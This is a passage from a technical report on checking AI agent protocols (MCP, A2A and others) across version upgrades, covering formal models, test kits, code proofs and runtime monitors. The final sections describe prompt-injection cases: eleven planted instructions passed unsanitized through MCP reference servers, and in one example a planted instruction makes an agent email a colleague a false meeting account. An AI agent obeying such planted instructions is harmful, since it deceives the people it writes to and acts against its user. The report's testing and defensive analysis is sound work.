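             /\ b' = b + 1 /\ a' = a /\ row' = row
Save      == row' \in {Writes(a), Writes(b)} /\ a' = a /\ b' = b
Convert   == a >= 11 /\ b >= 11 /\ row' = "new" /\ a' = a /\ b' = b
Readable  == row \in Reads(a) /\ row \in Reads(b)
```

The conditions `a <= b` and `b <= a` keep the controllers within one release of each other. `Convert` is the command that rewrites old tasks, and operators must run it before they install 0.12. The model has 13 reachable states, and `Readable` holds in all of them.

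Removing either precaution breaks the invariant. If operators skip 0.10 and upgrade one controller straight from 0.9 to 0.11, that controller can save a task that the other can't read. Chiang rejected a plan with this flaw because the old controllers would crash. If operators install 0.12 without converting old tasks first, the invariant can fail for a task that nobody has touched since the migration began, such as a payment waiting for approval. The shortest counterexample is five upgrades in a row with no `Save`.

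Operators can roll back from 0.11 to 0.10, which reads both formats. They can't go back to 0.9 once any controller has saved a task in the new format.

`Readable` is only a minimum requirement, because a controller can read a task and still misidentify its owner or pending operation. Suppose Ana asks the invoice agent for a payment, the agent pauses for her approval, and the operator upgrades the controllers before she answers.

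| Time | What must hold for Ana's task |
|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | The stored task records its owner and the exact payment awaiting approval, in a form that every controller can read |
| During the upgrade | Every controller finds the same owner, payment and state, and one approval leads to at most one payment |
| After the upgrade | The approval still covers only that payment, and no stored task needs the old parser |

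The `owner` field needs particular care because an older task may not have an owner recorded. The release notes reproduced with bartek-w's change describe a new feature that limits access to tasks and a later change that makes the field optional for compatibility between database versions. If a task has no owner, the new software might let anyone who knows its identifier continue it, in which case Bob could answer Ana's approval request, or it might let nobody continue it, leaving Ana's payment stuck. An operator can avoid both problems by adding the owner from a trusted record before the upgrade, or by finishing such tasks first.

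After an upgrade, an action can also succeed while its report fails. The 0.3 Python SDK tolerated updates in the wrong order, but the 1.0 SDK raises an error if an agent that tracks a task sends an update before the task itself. If Ana's agent pays the invoice and then sends an update first, as the old SDK allowed, her client may treat the payment as failed and request it again. The model needs separate steps for making and reporting the payment, and it must allow an upgrade between them.

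The single-payment rule can fail even when every conversion appears to work. Suppose only the new format has a field for marking an approval as used. A controller on 0.11 pays Ana's invoice and marks the approval. A controller still on 0.10 then reads the task, adds a comment and saves it in the old format, which drops the mark. The next controller to read the task finds the approval unmarked and pays again. `Readable` holds throughout. To prevent the second payment, the developers could store the mark somewhere that both releases preserve, or make 0.11 refuse such payments until the last 0.10 controller has stopped.

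## Testing whether running software matches the verified model

A proof that one approval leads to at most one payment applies to a model of the controllers, not to the code the company deploys. An SDK can lack a check that the specification requires, as OpenSSL in effect did when an off-by-one error kept it from detecting rollbacks to SSL 2.0. It can also contain a check that the specification doesn't mention, so that a flaw in the model doesn't exist in the software. Tests can reveal both kinds of difference, but only in the runs they cover.

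### Replaying a counterexample

TLC found that a modern server with no list of used approvals can pay a refund twice, through the steps `Ask`, `Approve`, `PayNew`, `PayNew`. To check whether a particular server does this, a tester writes an *adapter*, code that turns each step of the model into a call to the software.

| Step in the model | What the adapter does |
|---|---|
| `Ask` | Calls the refund tool and keeps the question and `requestState` it gets back |
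| `Approve` | Records "yes" as Ana's answer |
| `PayNew` | Repeats the call with the answer and the `requestState` |
| `PayNew` | Sends the same answer and `requestState` again, with a new request ID |

After each step, the test evaluates `paid <= 1`, the property that TLC checked. A fake payment service that counts refunds gives the right value for `paid`. The server's replies are a poor source, because a server may report success twice and pay once, or pay and crash before it replies.

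Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread's replays this way. They wrote an adapter by hand for each SDK because the calls differ. Shared code walks through the trace and evaluates the property after every step. For joined protocols, one process runs two adapters and the bridge between them.

If the replay breaks the property, the label is *Impl-Fail* when the specification forbids the behaviour and *Both-Fail* when the specification allows it. A double refund would be a *Both-Fail*, because MCP leaves it to the server to enforce single use.

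A replay that doesn't break the property is harder to interpret. The server may keep its own list of used approvals, or the adapter may have garbled the `requestState`, in which case the server refused the call for an unrelated reason. Before trusting the result, the tester should use the adapter to run an honest refund, which should succeed, and then repeat the replay against a server with the protection removed, which should pay twice.

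### AgentThread's 80 tests

Zheng and colleagues ran 80 implementation tests, compared with 42 in AgentRFC. They report two different counts of the specification findings that the tests confirmed. The middle column below shows the number marked as confirmed in their matrix of checks, and the last column shows the number in their summary of test results.

| Software | Tests | Confirmed, by the matrix | Confirmed, by the test summary |
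|---|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| A2A SDK | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent Client Protocol SDK | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent Network Protocol SDK | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent Communication Protocol SDK | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Joined protocols | 9 | – | – |
| MCP reference servers | 7 | – | – |
| Total | 80 | 12 | 20 |

The study's text uses the lower total, 12 of 35 findings, which is safer to cite. The results for MCP and A2A are the same under both totals.

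The 80 tests also mix two kinds of evidence. In a behavioural test, the software runs and reaches a state that breaks the property. In an inspection, the researchers read the source code or its type definitions and establish that something is missing, such as any function, endpoint or field for revoking a credential. Inspection supports a narrower conclusion, because a developer can still build the missing protection into an application. The summary marks each SDK's tests as including behavioural evidence but doesn't give the number of each kind. Of the nine tests on joined protocols, the four for MCP with the Agent Client Protocol were inspections only. A separate behavioural test then confirmed an injection across that pair.

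The reference-server tests fed three official MCP servers eleven planted instructions: five through web pages, three through a database and three through a Git repository. All eleven reached the client unsanitized. The tests did not measure how often a language model would have obeyed them.

The researchers tried to reproduce ten findings for MCP and A2A in software and succeeded with nine. The exception was an MCP check on whether the protocol fails safely, where the HTTP layer compensated for a gap in the session rules. This is a good argument for testing, since the model alone would have overstated the danger. But without further testing, the result can't be assumed to hold for a local server on stdio, which has no HTTP layer, or for MCP's July 2026 version, which changed the HTTP transport after these tests.

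### Rules with an owner and no mechanism

For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each control and whether the SDK enforces it. Their 35 records contain 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns the control to someone but the SDK has no mechanism for it. One example is MCP's rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs. The only security control with both an owner and enforcement was identity verification in the Agent Network Protocol. The other enforced controls concerned message formats and session lifecycles.

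An SDK isn't always the right place for a control. Whether text is dangerous depends on what the application does with it, so an SDK maintainer could reasonably leave sanitizing to the server's developer. But someone who compares two protocol versions by their MUSTs alone will overestimate the newer version's security. When a SHOULD becomes a MUST, users gain nothing until some software enforces it, so the comparison needs a column showing whether any does.

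### One trace against several builds

AgentThread tested one SDK version for each protocol. A tester can extend its method across versions by writing the trace in neutral events such as `Ask`, `Approve` and `Effect`, and writing one adapter for each version. The adapters map messages to events, as the dictionaries do. Compiler developers similarly run one program through several compilers and investigate any disagreement, a method William McKeeman called *differential testing* in 1998.

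Two versions of a protocol should differ in some ways, so each difference has to be classified. The first check is whether a property that held in the old build fails in the new one. If so, the guarantee is lost, even if the specification's maintainers meant to change the behaviour. If no guarantee is lost and a changed clause accounts for the difference, it is intended. Otherwise, if the neutral events are the same and only the messages differ, it is harmless. Any other difference needs investigation.

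The results below are illustrative and don't come from real software. The old build supports MCP 2025-11-25, and the new build supports 2026-07-28. The dual-era build supports both versions and still accepts requests from March 2025 clients.

| Trace | Old | New | Dual, legacy request | Dual, modern request | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send one approval once | 1 refund | 1 refund | 1 refund | 1 refund | No difference |
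| Send one approval twice | 1 refund | 2 refunds | 1 refund | 2 refunds | Lost guarantee |
| Present a token meant for another server | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Refused | Lost guarantee |
| Name one tool in the header and another in the body | Runs the body's tool | Refused | Runs the body's tool | Refused | Intended |
| Call a tool that doesn't exist | Refused | Refused, new wording | Refused | Refused, new wording | Harmless |
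| Use a closed session | Refused | Can't run | Refused | Can't run | Intended; needs a replacement |

The token failure appears only in the dual-era build, so testing the old and new builds separately would have missed it. In the last row, "can't run" must not count as a pass, or the test would be as vacuous as the session invariant. The replacement would test whether the server refuses an expired token.

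The test has to check the security property as well as compare outputs across builds. If every build accepted the wrong token, the outputs would match, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

A dual-era build also needs traces that switch paths partway through, because the attack on SPDM depended on such a switch. A trace of four requests can be sent in 16 ways if each request can take either path, and the table covers only the two that never switch. Many of the other 14 will fail immediately, for instance because a modern request can't answer a legacy question. Those that succeed are worth examining because they show where the two paths share state.

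### What MCP's conformance tests cover

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025) covers both clients and servers. The project published its conformance tests in January 2026, according to its *SDK Tiering System*. Since then, its *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* has required that any specification proposal that changes observable behaviour have a scenario in the test repository and a reference implementation that passes before it can become final. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer, described 2026-07-28 as the first version released under this requirement.

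Each scenario comes with a traceability file, which lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal next to the check that covers it or a reason for leaving it out. This is close to what a verifier needs, because it shows which of the clauses that changed between two versions have a test. The requirement to provide this file isn't retroactive, so older parts of the protocol may have none.

Conformance tests can miss security problems because they follow the specification's text. Checks for a SHOULD produce warnings instead of failures. If a server lets Bob use a `requestState` value issued to Alice, the suite would report at most a warning, because the specification only recommends binding the value to a user. Hardening advice is exempt from the testing requirement, and nobody is required to test that approvals can be used only once. When a new version drops a guarantee, its conformance tests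 drop it too, so an SDK can score 100% on both versions. Security tests written for one version should therefore be kept in a separate suite, organized by guarantee, and run against every later version.

MCP sorts SDKs into tiers, with Tier 1 requiring a 100% test pass rate and Tier 2 requiring 80%. A Tier 2 SDK could therefore fail a fifth of the tests, and its tier wouldn't show whether those tests concern login or progress messages. Model Context Protocol's *SDK tiers* also excludes experimental features and extensions, including the one for long-running tasks. A published report for the MCP Java SDK is more useful than a tier because it separates the results: 40 of 40 server tests passed, 9 of 10 client checks passed, and the authorization tests had 196 passes, no failures and one warning.

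Plain, a web framework, runs the suite against its MCP server with the version set to 2026-07-28 and keeps a file of the checks that the server doesn't yet pass. Such a list helps a project tell new failures from old ones. But if a security check is on the list, the build can keep passing for months while the flaw remains, so security entries should have an owner and a deadline.

### Testing cooperation and testing refusal in A2A

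A2A's official tools show the difference between interoperability tests and security tests. Interoperability tests check whether programs that follow the protocol can communicate, so an agent that accepted every request from anyone would do very well on them. Security tests send messages that the software should refuse.

a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), the project's integration test kit, is mainly about interoperability. It starts a group of agents built with different SDKs and versions, then sends a nested instruction that passes from agent to agent along every connection exactly once. Take an SDK under development together with the stable Python and Go agents for 0.3 and 1.0. These five agents have 20 directed connections, and one instruction can cover them all. Developers can run the kit on each proposed code change and again every night, which makes it a much better guard against broken compatibility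 than the six pairings tested in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*.

In an ordinary run, the kit checks the record of the route in the final response. This check would miss an agent that ignored access tokens, because that agent would return the same record. In May 2026, tests of error handling, agent cards and task listing were still on the kit's list of future work.

a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* checks a single agent against the specification, in a version written for 0.3. It includes authentication among the capabilities it tests, and it tests a capability only if the agent's card declares it. This catches agents that advertise features they don't have. It also means that if an upgrade accidentally removes a login method from the card, the matching tests may be skipped and the report may look cleaner than before. A comparison of two versions should therefore include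 the list of tests that ran. The kit's "recommended" level, which it describes as production-ready, requires only 85% of capability tests to pass, so this score can't establish that authentication works.

The Java SDK combines both approaches. Its 0.3 compatibility layer has multi-version integration tests and a 0.3 conformance suite for all three of A2A's transports, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*. The layer also formats each push notification for the version the client registered under, which deals with the unreadable notifications described earlier. But passing tests in an SDK doesn't guarantee much about deployed agents. UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance* cites a report from A2A's maintainers that compliance among real endpoints is close to zero.

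A security test for A2A could start from two rules that Ghumare takes from the specification. An agent should let callers read only the tasks they may access, and its errors shouldn't reveal whether a forbidden task exists. The test creates a task for Ana and then, as Bob, requests that task and one with a random identifier. Both requests must fail, and the replies must match. The tester should send both requests in versions 1.0 and 0.3, because the compatibility code may handle errors differently.

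### OpenClaw's models with deliberate faults

OpenClaw calls its collection of TLA+ models a security regression suite, but the models don't run the software as tests do. They cover authorization, the separation of users' sessions, access to tools and unsafe configuration. Many come in pairs, one correct and one faulty, like the approval token models described earlier.

In another pair, strangers who want to message the agent must first send a pairing request, and the software limits how many can be pending. Suppose the limit is three and two are pending when two more arrive together. In the faulty model, the software counts the requests and adds a new one in separate steps:

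```
request A : counts 2 pending
request B : counts 2 pending
request A : adds itself, 3 pending
request B : adds itself, 4 pending
```

The correct model counts the pending requests and adds the new one in a single step, so request B has to wait because three are already pending. If the faulty model ever starts passing, the models can probably no longer represent the race.

OpenClaw's documentation states that the suite doesn't prove OpenClaw is secure in all respects and doesn't verify the full TypeScript code. It adds that the results hold only within TLC's limits and that some claims assume a correct deployment and configuration. The repository that held the models is no longer publicly reachable, so outsiders can't currently reproduce the results.

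The January 2026 README of *clawdbot formal models*, written when the project had an earlier name, describes a partial remedy for models that no longer match the code. A script extracts the tool groups and aliases from the source code and writes them to a file, so that the project can compare them with the model's constants. This comparison can catch a tool being moved to another group, but not a change that makes the software run a command before checking the approval, because that changes the logic and not the constants.

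### Proofs about the code

Deriving the model from the code gives a stronger link. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi wrote RefTLS, a working implementation of TLS 1.0 to 1.3 in JavaScript. A tool translates its protocol core into a ProVerif model, so a change to the core also changes the model. The proof still depends on the translator and on the code outside the core.

Another approach is to prove properties of the code directly. *A Generic Methodology for the Modular Verification of Security Protocol Implementations* (Arquint, Schwerhoff and colleagues, 2023) does this for several protocols written in Go, including WireGuard, which encrypts network traffic. The developer gives each function a contract stating what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A tool then proves separately that each function meets its contract, using only the contracts of the functions it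 calls. To reason about attackers, the proof uses a record of what all the parties have done, which doesn't exist in the running program. Every function that adds to this record must preserve the record's invariants. For WireGuard, the researchers proved injective agreement, which rules out replays.

For the refund tool, the contract of the payment function could require a permit that the approval creates and the payment uses up:

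```
approve(r)  afterwards: one permit for refund r exists
pay(r)      before:     one permit for refund r exists
            afterwards: that permit is gone
```

A server that pays twice for one approval would fail this proof, because the second call has no permit. The permit works like the ordinary `Ok` fact in the Tamarin model. After a version change, the developer has to redo the proofs only for functions whose code or contract changed and for functions that call one whose contract changed. A dual-era server could use the same `pay` for both versions, so both paths would have to obtain a permit.

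Writing contracts for a whole SDK would take a lot of work. *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, also by Arquint and colleagues, reduces this work by proving only a small core and using automatic analysis to check that the remaining code doesn't interfere. In a production Go program of more than 100,000 lines, the core was about 1% of the code. In an MCP SDK, the core might consist of the token check, the handling of `requestState` and the choice of version. The Python and TypeScript SDKs would probably be harder to verify than Go code because those languages let programs do more that a verifier can't predict.

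### Monitors

A *runtime monitor* checks a property while the software runs. It can enforce single-use approvals with a table of counters that start at zero:

```
on Approve(p, op, x):  unused[p, op, x] := unused[p, op, x] + 1
on Effect(p, op, x):   if unused[p, op, x] = 0, block it
                       otherwise unused[p, op, x] := unused[p, op, x] - 1
```

Because the monitor works on neutral events, it can cover both versions of MCP. On a modern server, it would block the second refund, restoring the guarantee lost in the upgrade. This requires server-side memory. If several replicas share the work, they also have to share the table and update it in one step. Otherwise, two of them could use the same approval at the same time.

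The monitor has to sit between the server's decision and the payment, since one that reads logs afterwards can only report the loss. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor which works by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't ensure that a server eventually revokes a credential. Because it observes one run at a time, it also wouldn't detect that the error message reveals whether Alice once had a basket.

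Logs can also be used to test the model. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, recorded runs of a Microsoft system written in C++ and used TLC to check whether their TLA+ model allowed each one. A rejected run means either the code or the model is wrong. Unlike replaying counterexamples, this method can find behaviour that the model lacks, provided it occurs in a logged run. For a fleet that is partway through an upgrade, the logs would need to record which version each party used.

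### What a language model does with a message

Contracts and monitors can guarantee that a server deletes a file only after Ana approves, whatever the language model requests, but they can't guarantee how the model will interpret a web page or a tool's output. Zheng and Zhang compare prompt injection with older attacks such as SQL injection, where hostile text reaches a parser with fixed rules. In an agent, a language model takes the parser's place, and its behaviour is probabilistic. The protocol's specification has no rule for which sentences the model will treat as instructions, so there is nothing to verify that behaviour against.

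An attack can succeed even when every check works. Suppose Ana allows her agent to send email to colleagues, and a planted instruction makes it send one of them a false account of a meeting. The token is valid, the recipient is allowed and the message is well formed. A monitor could require Ana to approve each email, but this would stop the attack only if she noticed that the account was false.

Developers can estimate how often a language model obeys planted instructions by testing it. If the model resists all of 300 independent attempts, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attempts like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. The rate can also change when a developer replaces the language model or rewrites a tool's description, even if the protocol version stays the same, so those changes need a new measurement too.
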